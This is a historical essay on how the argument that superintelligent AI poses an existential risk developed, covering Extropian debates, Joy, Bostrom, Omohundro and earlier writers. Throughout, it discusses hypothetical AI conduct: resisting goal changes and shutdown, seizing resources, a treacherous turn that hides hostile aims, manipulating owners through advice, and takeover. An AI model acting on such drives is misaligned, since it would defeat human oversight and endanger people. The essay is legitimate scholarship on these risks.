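Three weeks later someone proposed permanently fixing certain values in a new superhuman mind. Yudkowsky called this line of thought "the greatest known danger to humanity", ahead of nuclear war and grey goo. He argued that a fixed command to protect people would interfere with whatever ethics the mind would otherwise have developed. The mind would look for a way round the command and almost certainly find one, and it might then kill us. Even if the command held, he feared it would lead to a well-meaning dictatorship like the one in Williamson's "With Folded Hands".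 More and Voss, by contrast, worried about what would happen if people failed to choose an AI's values.

By September 1998 he was less sure that ethical machines would spare us. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) he wrote that they might take us apart "for spare atoms", since efficiency might require it. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and said that his commitment would be much the same whether the chance of that was 0 or 90 per cent. He had come close to Moravec's position. Eugene Leitl (1998) had expressed a similar fatalism earlier that year in a thread headed *Singularity or Holocaust?*, where he doubted that anyone could make the singularity more benign, or that the Extropians could make a major difference.

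In March 1999 Yudkowsky argued that building AI quickly was also the safest course. *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a reply by den Otter (1999), quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015 and thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. He accepted that AI might be hostile, but thought the war would leave no hope at all.

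Den Otter, by contrast, argued that any superhuman being was an unacceptable threat to everyone else, so a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become superhuman himself. When another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested vetting the first people to upload, den Otter replied that lie detectors would catch only the bad liars, and that even a saint's ethics might change completely after uploading. He proposed that a small group pool its money and upload at the same moment, so that nobody would have to trust whoever went first.

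Yudkowsky replied that if only one person could ever become superhuman, den Otter's chance of being that person was at most one in a hundred, whereas a friendly AI would upgrade everyone. On those figures, den Otter should prefer AI as long as its chance of being friendly was better than 1 per cent, so Yudkowsky could say that his conclusion held almost regardless of how likely AI was to be hostile. But his comparison left out a third option, holding AI back while people learned how to make it safe. He ruled this out because he expected the war to come first, and he predicted it would happen before 2015, which it did not.

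In July den Otter called the AI plan "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He pointed out that Yudkowsky's own timetable had nanotechnology arriving in 2015 and AI in 2020, so people would have to survive five years of nanotechnology before AI could help them. He argued that people could hide from dangerous nanomachines or fight them, but could not do either against a superior intelligence.

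Yudkowsky reopened the argument on 12 March 2000 in a post titled *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000). It summarizes den Otter's frequent objection that any set of goals requires survival as a subgoal and that other minds compete for resources, so any superhuman mind will treat every potential rival as a threat. This is the power claim in the general form that Good's 1970 account lacked. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can need to survive without needing to take everything. He imagined a guardian mind, the "Sysop", instructed to let every person upload and to stop people from harming one another. Destroying humans would defeat the Sysop's purpose. This is a good answer for a machine with those instructions, but it leaves open whether anyone would manage to write them correctly.

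Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute that July. He had proposed an institution to reach the singularity in *The Plan to Singularity*, and he came to think only later that hurrying was a mistake. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, an article about a recent debate between him and three other veterans of the list, describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence.

### Bill Joy's call to give it up

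The best-known reaction from outside the movement came from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a technology conference. Kurzweil looked forward to merging with machines, and Joy was alarmed by how plausible he made it sound.

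Joy thought these technologies differed from earlier weapons, such as bombs that explode only once, because a single robot or engineered germ could copy itself many times. Making them would not require a large factory or rare materials, so a small group with the right knowledge could do what had once taken a state. Much of his essay is therefore about accidents and misuse. His discussion of intelligent robots drew on Moravec, who had written that species seldom survive an encounter with superior competitors. Joy accepted this forecast but did not share Moravec's calm about it.

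Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting research into the most dangerous technologies and even the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. More replied a month later in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling the idea unrealistic and accusing Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on the subject. The charge of ignorance seems harsh, as Joy had discussed Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil at some length.

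The first charge is more serious. Vinge had already argued in 1993 that banning a technology merely ensures that someone else gets it. Joy's best reply was that the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons in 1969 and an international treaty had followed. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

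## When were the parts first joined into the present argument?

Joy's call for restraint appeared in April 2000. Three months later Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Over the next fourteen years he, Bostrom and a few others assembled the present argument that superintelligence poses an existential risk.

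### The Singularity Institute changes course

Yudkowsky argued early on that he should hurry to build a superintelligence whether or not moral value exists. If it does, the machine would be clever enough to discover it. If it does not, a world in which the machine kills everyone would be no worse than this one. This argument leaves out the possibility that a machine might work out exactly what is good for people and be unmoved by it, just as a historian can master the rules of duelling without ever challenging anyone.

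By 2001, Yudkowsky no longer relied on machines becoming good by themselves. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for a "Friendly" AI, one whose actions help people and do not harm them. He expected such a machine to surpass human intelligence quickly and by a wide margin, since it could rewrite itself, add hardware and run on transistors much faster than brain cells. Safeguards therefore could not depend on the machine being fairly stupid or believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. Safety then depended on its goals, and he wrote that the harm from getting them wrong could be "arbitrarily large".

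Yudkowsky also criticised expecting machines to behave like people. Selfishness is a product of evolution, he argued, so a machine would have no natural urge to rebel like Čapek's robots. He was less worried than he later became about machines that carry out instructions too literally. He imagined a sceptic describing an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and kills humanity in the course of turning the solar system into computing equipment. He replied that everyone in the sceptic's audience can tell that this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might not need crude restrictions. But understanding these judgements is not enough, because the AI must also act on them.

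Yudkowsky had circulated a draft on the Extropians' mailing list before the official launch. Enthusiasts could read the work as help with building a superintelligence. Goertzel, who was trying to build intelligent software, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and the relinquishment that Joy had proposed.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he stopped trying to build the machine soon in late 2002, when he understood that a person could do everything he was supposed to do, "and Nature was still allowed to kill you". He had spent six years avoiding any real change to his plans, and now had to admit that he did not yet know how to do this. In his 1999 reply to den Otter, he had defended AI as less dangerous than the alternatives. The realisation undermined that defence, because even the best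 available plan could kill everyone.

Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety beforehand was unlikely to win the race. Yudkowsky answered that the people in a hurry had not understood even the basic problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers". Legg was probably right about who would finish first, but finishing first would be worth little if the unsolved problems were as deadly as Yudkowsky thought.

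### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), by then at Oxford, gave the subject its vocabulary in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

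In Bostrom's definition of existential risk, "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes more than humanity, so the disappearance of our species need not be a disaster if worthy successors replace us. "Permanently" excludes a ten-year worldwide Nazi-style empire, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. "Risk" depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere, even though we now know that this was impossible.

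The most important word in Bostrom's definition is "potential", because it means the future is judged against what it might have been rather than against the present. Bostrom thought that people might one day become "posthuman", with far greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives. If much of our potential lies there, permanently failing to reach it is a drastic loss, even if nobody dies early and nobody notices. By this definition, people who lived contentedly for another million years with the technology of 2002 would have suffered an existential disaster, which Bostrom called technological arrest. He concluded that without technology our chance of avoiding existential disaster would be nil. The definition therefore depends on a disputed view of the good future, though a reader who rejects that view can still worry about extinction.

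He divided the disasters into four kinds:

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but never becomes posthuman.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence under both "bangs" and "shrieks", because a machine might kill us or might impose faulty goals on a world that survives. His example of a bang was a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft on Friendly AI for more.

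AI was only one of the dangers the paper covered. In his rough ranking of bangs by likelihood, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but this was a personal judgement about all the dangers on his list. He also named superintelligence among the technologies most worth speeding up, because it could protect us from other dangers.

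### The paperclip machine

The next year, Bostrom (2003) devoted a paper to AI, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that reaching human-level AI looks much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days. The first superintelligence might then have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. The outcome would depend on its top goal, which need not be one a human would have and could be, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible.

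In the example, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in a machine's goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom's explanation was that a machine that wants X has a reason to keep wanting X if it expects that wanting Y instead would make X less likely. He meant this partly as good news, because a machine that started out friendly to us would have the same reason to stay friendly.

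He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that we will probably face its risks sooner or later, but that a safe superintelligence could spare us the risks of nanotechnology. For example, nanotechnology might carry a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and superintelligence 30 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, our chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, so the total risk is 44 per cent.

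The order matters less if people use the extra time well. If they cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent while they wait, the chance of surviving both rises to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and the total risk falls to 28 per cent. Waiting is then slightly safer. Bostrom asked for great care but did not consider how much care people could take while also going as fast as possible.

### Why extinction outweighs delay

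The stakes claim entered the argument through a separate paper, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimated how many potential lives people lose by being slow to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Together, the stars could therefore run 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

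He offered a lower estimate for readers who doubted that computers could run minds. Ten billion biological people around each star would make 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom argued that these figures support caution, even though they seem to support the Extropians' impatience. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can probably change the date of expansion only by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, adding one percentage point to the chance of having it is worth ten million years. Someone who wants the greatest total of worthwhile lives should therefore accept a delay of that length to reduce the risk by a single point, and should put reducing existential risk well ahead of any other goal.

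Before Bostrom, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that extinction is bad partly because of the people who would never live. He said the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Bostrom added an estimate of the size of the loss and compared it with the loss from delay.

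The argument works on any view that counts a large part of each life's value in full, however many other happy people there are, and does not heavily discount future lives. It does not require strict utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The result changes if we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would then take about forty years from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, a loss he placed in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. If some living people might survive to enjoy the distant future, they would gain enormously from it, but they would also have a reason to reach it sooner, before they die of old age.

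The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use it to argue for giving great weight to the far future usually mean the loss from never expanding, whereas Bostrom's subtitle refers to delay. His calculation isn't specific to AI and would apply equally to an asteroid, so the case for AI risk required a separate argument that AI was likely to cause the loss.

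### Why a chess robot might resist its owner

An easy reply to the paperclip machine example is to choose a different goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, answered this reply in 2008 at a conference on human-level AI. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that a machine with harmless goals can still do harm, and that almost any advanced system will develop certain "drives" unless its designers counteract them. In his ten-minute presentation, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot that only plays chess.

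The robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and it can change its own software. A change that helps it learn faster will help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a mistake that altered its goal would spoil every later game, so it also has a reason to study itself carefully and write down exactly what its goal is.

Omohundro expected the machine to write its goal as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. Otherwise its preferences might be circular. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving and never be satisfied. Other agents could exploit circular preferences, but a machine that can inspect its own design could remove them first.

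Next, the robot protects this function from change. Omohundro imagined a machine that loves books, until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The machine has a reason to prevent the change because that future is terrible by its present goal. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a machine that might add a desire for revenge to its goals, even when this harms the machine itself, and show the new goal to its rivals so that they believe its threats.

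A robot built to play chess must stay on, because it can't win games when it is switched off. It also benefits from getting more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and a goal about chess includes no rule against hurting people to get them. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro's argument gives the reasoning behind the power claim. Den Otter had asserted something similar on the Extropians' list, but he was thinking of rivals who fear each other. Omohundro's argument holds even without rivals, and it applies equally to a machine built to forecast the weather, which cannot make forecasts if someone turns it off.

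*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues, against Omohundro, that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of real chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, compared only board positions, so it could not consider being unplugged. Omohundro's reasoning applies only to a machine that can predict how its actions will affect the world, including itself. The objection therefore shows that skill alone does not produce the drives, but it doesn't show that a machine that plans in the real world would lack them.

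The goal also has to be open-ended in some way. Omohundro returned to the example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), where the robot's aim was to win as many games as possible against good players. A robot that had to win only one game would seem to have much less reason to seize a power station.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired Omohundro's idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on Omohundro's idea, holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom named five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

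Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which makes the orthogonality thesis easier to defend. He borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. We may call the man irrational, but he could still be brilliant at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine might plan superbly and be unable to grasp them. This contradicts the first half of the young Yudkowsky's dilemma.

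Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the second thesis but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that most people have good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do it. He was also more cautious than Omohundro about whether agents need consistent beliefs. If an agent never expects anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs through bets, it loses little by keeping them and may save some effort.

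He thought that limited goals were less safe than they seem. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if using resources carried no penalty and no other goal competed for them, the machine might never stop. A designer could prevent this by penalizing further effort, so the example shows that limiting a goal takes care, not that it is impossible.

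The first thesis means we cannot assume that a superintelligence will be kind or wise in the way we hope very clever people are. The second means we cannot assume that a superintelligence with a strange but innocent goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, will leave us alone. People use matter and energy that the machine could turn into computers, and they might interfere with it. It may cooperate with us while that helps it calculate, as Forste had hoped in 1996, but its behaviour would take "a sinister turn" once it could get more digits by destroying us.

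Orthogonality by itself shows only that a badly directed superintelligence is possible. To conclude that one is likely, Bostrom needed a claim about which goals a machine is likely to have, and he said only that it is probably easier to build a machine that values digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He also admitted that other powerful agents might change what a machine has reason to do.

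### *Superintelligence* and the first complete argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts all six claims in order. It starts with capability and describes several routes to a machine more capable than humans, such as writing one from scratch or copying a human brain in software, so that the claim does not depend on any one route.

Bostrom replaced Good's "unquestionably" with a formula for how fast a system's intelligence grows: the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", his term for how hard it is to improve. Once the machine does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount in each period. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Bostrom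 expected an explosive rise, but nobody had measured recalcitrance, so the formula identifies what is in dispute without settling it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critical essay, similarly complains that in the early and middle 2000s supporters of a very fast rise left many possible counterarguments unanswered.

AI could also advance quickly without any redesign. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article from the same year, Muehlhauser and Bostrom considered what would happen if human-level software arrived after powerful computers had become cheap and plentiful. People could then copy the first such program until the copies outnumbered humans.

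Bostrom then argued in the book that a project that pulls ahead fast enough may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He used the two theses of 2012 to explain why a machine with that lead might have goals we would hate and why it would use the lead against us. In later chapters, he explained that the goals are hard to get right because nobody knows how to write down everything people value. He concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. To show what was at stake, he extended his 2003 estimate to the reachable universe and arrived at 10⁵⁸ possible lives.

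| Work | Capability | Speed | Goal | Power | Outcome | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Assumed | Argued briefly | Argued | One example | Stated | Stated |
| Bostrom on ethics, 2003 | Argued briefly | Argued briefly | Argued briefly | Guarding goals only | Stated | Mentioned |
| Bostrom on delay, 2003 | – | – | – | – | – | Argued |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Assumed | Self-improvement only | Mentioned | Argued | – | – |
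| Bostrom, 2012 | Assumed | Mentioned | Argued in part | Argued | Stated | – |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |

*Superintelligence* is the first complete argument, if a complete argument must give reasons for every step. The 2003 paper on ethics comes close in a few pages, but the disaster it describes depends on one silly goal. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI, in a book on global catastrophes, is a stronger rival. He discussed capability, speed and goals at length, but dealt with the power claim mainly by remarking that we are made of atoms the machine could use for something else. Someone who requires only that a text state the steps could reasonably choose that chapter.

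In 2012 Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, thought that its case was still incomplete. That year Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his objections was that people could build AI as a tool that gives advice, as a map program suggests a route, instead of an agent that acts. Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the objection about tools in the second group. Bostrom's book has a chapter on tools and their alternatives.

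Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* restated earlier ideas. The intelligence explosion came from Good, the worry about a machine with the wrong purpose came from Wiener, and the case for convergent goals came from Omohundro by way of Bostrom's own 2012 paper. Bostrom mainly added an analysis of how quickly machine intelligence might increase, an account of how a lead in intelligence could become control of the world, and the treacherous turn, which gives a reason to distrust a machine's good behaviour while it is still weak.

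He also changed his advice. In 2003 he wanted superintelligence built as soon as it could be done carefully. By 2014 he was comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and he wanted people to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

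## Did the futurists take the idea from the older writers, or find it again?

Most of the ideas in Bostrom's 2014 book had appeared in print decades earlier, but he and the other futurists could have thought of them independently. A citation is the best evidence of influence, but it proves only that the later writer knew the earlier work by then. They may have had the idea first and found the earlier work afterwards. Personal contact shows only that an idea could have passed between two people, and people may misremember where they got an idea.

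Similar ideas are weak evidence of borrowing unless the wording is similar too. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that "the survival of man may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". This is the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper with "may" added, so Lukasiewicz must have got it from Good, directly or at second hand.

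### From fiction to the computer scientists

In his 1951 talk, Turing imagined machines that would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control eventually, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Muehlhauser's timeline starts with Butler and quotes this sentence, but stops at "take control" and so leaves out the reference to Butler. Turing knew the novel and recognised his own forecast in it, but he may not have got the idea there, since he was already thinking about how machines might learn.

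The other links from Butler are weaker. pedrochaves writes that Čapek and Campbell picked up Butler's idea, but their similar plots do not prove it. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, serialized in the 1960s, is a better case. Its history includes the "Butlerian Jihad", a 93-year crusade that ended with a ban on thinking machines. Sci Phi Journal calls the name an allusion to Samuel Butler, while Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* says only that he "possibly" inspired it. The name and the subject both match, so the allusion seems likely. Vinge cited *Dune* in 1993, but only as an example of a ban that he thought would fail in real life.

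Within science fiction, the editor John Campbell connects many of the stories. He wrote "The Last Evolution" and edited *Astounding* and its successor *Analog* from the late 1930s until 1971, publishing "Runaround" and "With Folded Hands". Vinge's notes to his 1993 essay show that *Analog* also serialised *Dune* and, in March 1966, printed Vinge's own story "Bookworm, Run!". Campbell may not have influenced Vinge directly, but Vinge was writing for a magazine whose readers had been arguing about dangerous machines for a generation.

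Good also acknowledged fiction. He remarked that people outside science fiction seldom discuss the intelligence explosion, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", as flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes him. He named no story there. His remarks show that he knew novelists had reached the idea, but not that he took it from them.

Good's work on *2001: A Space Odyssey* is evidence of influence in the other direction, from him to science fiction. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from his last university, he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise the director, Stanley Kubrick, on the science. A later post by Virginia Tech's archivists says that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. That is a guess, and Kubrick had started filming in England at the end of 1965, so a visit in 1967 would have come too late to affect much of the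 plot. Good's influence on the novel is clearer, because IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Clarke named Good and Minsky in 1968 to explain how HAL could think.

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Minsky also advised on the film. He drew on fiction more openly than any other founder of AI. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that people who leave the choice of means to a servant may learn too late that the servant misunderstood their goals. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". He thought the "ultimate risk" would come from programs that make themselves more powerful, because "the slightest accident of careless design" could put their goals ahead of ours. He cited Williamson's humanoids, Colossus, HAL and the villain of Vinge's novella as examples of this risk.

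Minsky therefore joined the speed claim to the goal claim in a few sentences and illustrated them with stories. The online text is a revised version, but a later post by Muehlhauser, copied on Longterm Wiki, quotes the warning about self-improving programs from the original and dates it to 1983, so Minsky did not add it after the subject became fashionable.

Wiener had also used "The Monkey's Paw" in 1960, and he and Minsky both worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until Wiener died in 1964. Minsky may well have got the comparison from him. But it is a famous tale about careless wishes, and anyone looking for an example might choose it.

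### Vinge and his young reader

Vinge was both a futurist and a science fiction writer. He began publishing stories in 1965, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* reports that he taught for almost thirty years and that many programmers read science fiction for ideas.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile. He also quoted a 1958 tribute in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled von Neumann talking about an approaching "singularity" in human history, but noted that von Neumann still seemed to mean ordinary technical progress. To show that people had increasingly recognised the danger since the 1960s, Vinge cited four works, three of them fiction. Two of the four were his own, and another was by the physicist Hannes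 Alfvén, who had published it under a pseudonym.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) says that Vinge "draws heavily" on Good. That describes the essay fairly, but it doesn't settle whether Vinge had developed the idea in his stories before he found Good. One of his notes suggests he had not. He clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", the principle that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. He could not find where Good had said it, so he asked in print for help. If he remembered correctly, he knew of Good's thinking about superior beings around the time he began to write about them himself.

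The link from Vinge to Yudkowsky is the best documented. In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had borrowed a collection of Vinge's stories from the library and read, in the second paragraph of page 47, that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" beyond our understanding. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, a few months after reading the passage. He was recalling the passage about two years after he read it, and he gave a page number that anyone could check.

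However, the passage gave him a new goal to hurry towards rather than making him afraid. He had grown up wanting to upload his mind and explore the galaxy. He took the claim about speed from Vinge years before he accepted that the result might be a disaster.

Other members met Vinge too. An editor of *The Transhumanist Reader* recalled meeting him in the 1990s, in a comment on the blog Noahpinion after Vinge's death. Vinge also took part in the list's 1998 discussion, which is better evidence of contact because the messages survive.

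| Link | Evidence | Kind of evidence | What may have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler to Turing, 1951 | Turing names *Erewhon* | Citation | The prospect of machines taking control |
| Butler to Čapek and Campbell | Machines outlast or replace people | Similarity | Unknown |
| Butler to Herbert to Vinge | "Butlerian" in *Dune*, which Vinge cites | Probable allusion, then citation | A ban on thinking machines |
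| Science fiction to Good, 1965 | He recommends the genre but names no story | General acknowledgement | Perhaps the speed claim |
| Good to *2001*, 1968 | He advised Kubrick, and Clarke used his name | Contact and citation | An explanation of how HAL thinks |
| Williamson, Jones and Clarke to Minsky | He names their machines | Citation | Examples for the goal claim |
| Wiener to Minsky | The same tale and the same university | Similarity, with possible contact | Perhaps the goal claim |
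| Good to Vinge, 1993 | A long quotation, and a memory from the 1960s | Citation and recollection | The speed claim |
| Vinge to Yudkowsky, 1996 | Yudkowsky's own account | Recollection after two years | The speed claim, without the fear |

### Signs that they found it again

Muehlhauser published his timeline on 31 March 2012, nearly twelve years after Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute. A reader doubted it had been worth his time, since most people on the site had little interest in history for its own sake. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work. He had thought there was a remote chance that the old literature contained a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he found none.

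This might mean that the futurists had worked everything out again independently, or that the old ideas had reached them second-hand. By 2012 Muehlhauser had read people who had read Vinge, who had read Good, so he could recognise everything in Good even if nobody had rediscovered it. He had also read Good's 1965 paragraph himself before he knew what transhumanism was. A better test is whether the futurists reached ideas found in older works that nobody in their circle seems to have read.

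The strongest candidate for rediscovery is an idea in Good's 1970 paper. Good explained how a machine could keep itself switched on by giving its owners sensible advice about staff, and nobody seems to have cited the paper on this subject until 2012. In 1996 Bostrom told the Extropians list that a machine might steer a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable. He probably hadn't read Good's paper. He may have adapted Vinge's prisoner, who gets free by offering "helpful advice", but Vinge did not cite the paper either. The first half of the list's archive is too patchy to rule out that a member mentioned it.

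Wiener's case is similar. He made the goal claim in *Science*, where any researcher could find it, but Muehlhauser's timeline omits him. Muehlhauser credits Good's 1959 lecture with the idea that machines need friendly goals, and Williamson with the idea that giving them such goals is difficult. Muehlhauser had employed assistants to look for early statements of the goal claim, but he apparently missed the most famous one or didn't think it worth including. More and Voss probably did not get their worries about a machine's values from Wiener, directly or indirectly. They could have got them from Asimov, whose laws almost everyone in the field knew, or by thinking about the problem themselves.

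### Did they adopt respectable ancestors?

Transhumanists had a reason to look for distinguished predecessors, because their movement had an odd reputation. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to develop a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism". In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traced the movement back through the Enlightenment and the Renaissance to the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh.

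Some of these links to older writers are resemblances, not evidence of influence. Bostrom writes that transhumanism has only "surface-level similarities" with Nietzsche, and probably has as much or more in common with John Stuart Mill. That doesn't show that transhumanists took their ideas from Mill, who is also a more respectable ancestor to claim. But Bostrom includes embarrassing parts of the movement's history too. He describes two companies that froze their dead clients, went bankrupt and let them thaw, and he makes fun of a futurist who counted plastic surgery and frequent travel as signs of becoming posthuman.

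His history of AI goes from the golem and Čapek to Asimov, Stanislaw Lem and Clarke, and then to Turing, von Neumann, Good and Vinge. It doesn't mention Butler or Wiener. He compares mythology to a kindergarten, science fiction to a school and technological prediction to a college. He says Good first stated the hypothesis clearly in 1965, although Good had described the explosion in a 1959 lecture. When he quotes Good, he leaves out the condition about docility, which Vinge had kept.

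Butler is the first entry in Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, so the futurists seem to have recognized him as a predecessor quite late. He may have influenced them through Turing or *Dune*, but there is little sign that they had read him. Muehlhauser said he wanted to show how many people had contributed, reduce "hero worship" and learn how often people reach these conclusions independently. A timeline that did this would have made Yudkowsky look less original. But one reader noticed that it could also "signal to the casual reader" that such publications went back many decades.

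Good is different, because Vinge had quoted him long before Bostrom's association existed. Vinge probably wasn't concerned only with respectability, since in the same essay he cited *Dune* and his own magazine stories and admitted that he had lost a reference. But as a novelist addressing a NASA symposium, he may also have wanted the authority of a distinguished statistician.

### Why people could reach it separately

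The historian Thomas Moynihan gives a reason to expect independent discovery. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he argues that for most of Western history people could not really conceive of human extinction, because they assumed that nothing valuable could disappear from the universe for good. Aristotle thought that people had found and lost every art infinitely often. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see was inhabited. Religious people expected an apocalypse, but a religious apocalypse has a purpose and usually leads to an afterlife, whereas extinction would be a pointless accident after which the universe carried on.

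Three developments changed this. Fossils showed that species go extinct, Darwin placed humans among the other animal species, and probability theory gave people a way to reason about events that had never happened. By the 1890s, H. G. Wells could blame "the excessive egotism of the human animal" for people's difficulty in believing that humans might die out.

Similar conclusions are weaker evidence of borrowing than they look, because people with shared influences can reach the same idea separately. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection on their own, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population. Butler and Eliot both knew Darwin's ideas, and the Extropians had grown up with evolution, computers and the threat of nuclear war. Anyone with that background who asked what would happen if machines surpassed us could soon think of human extinction.

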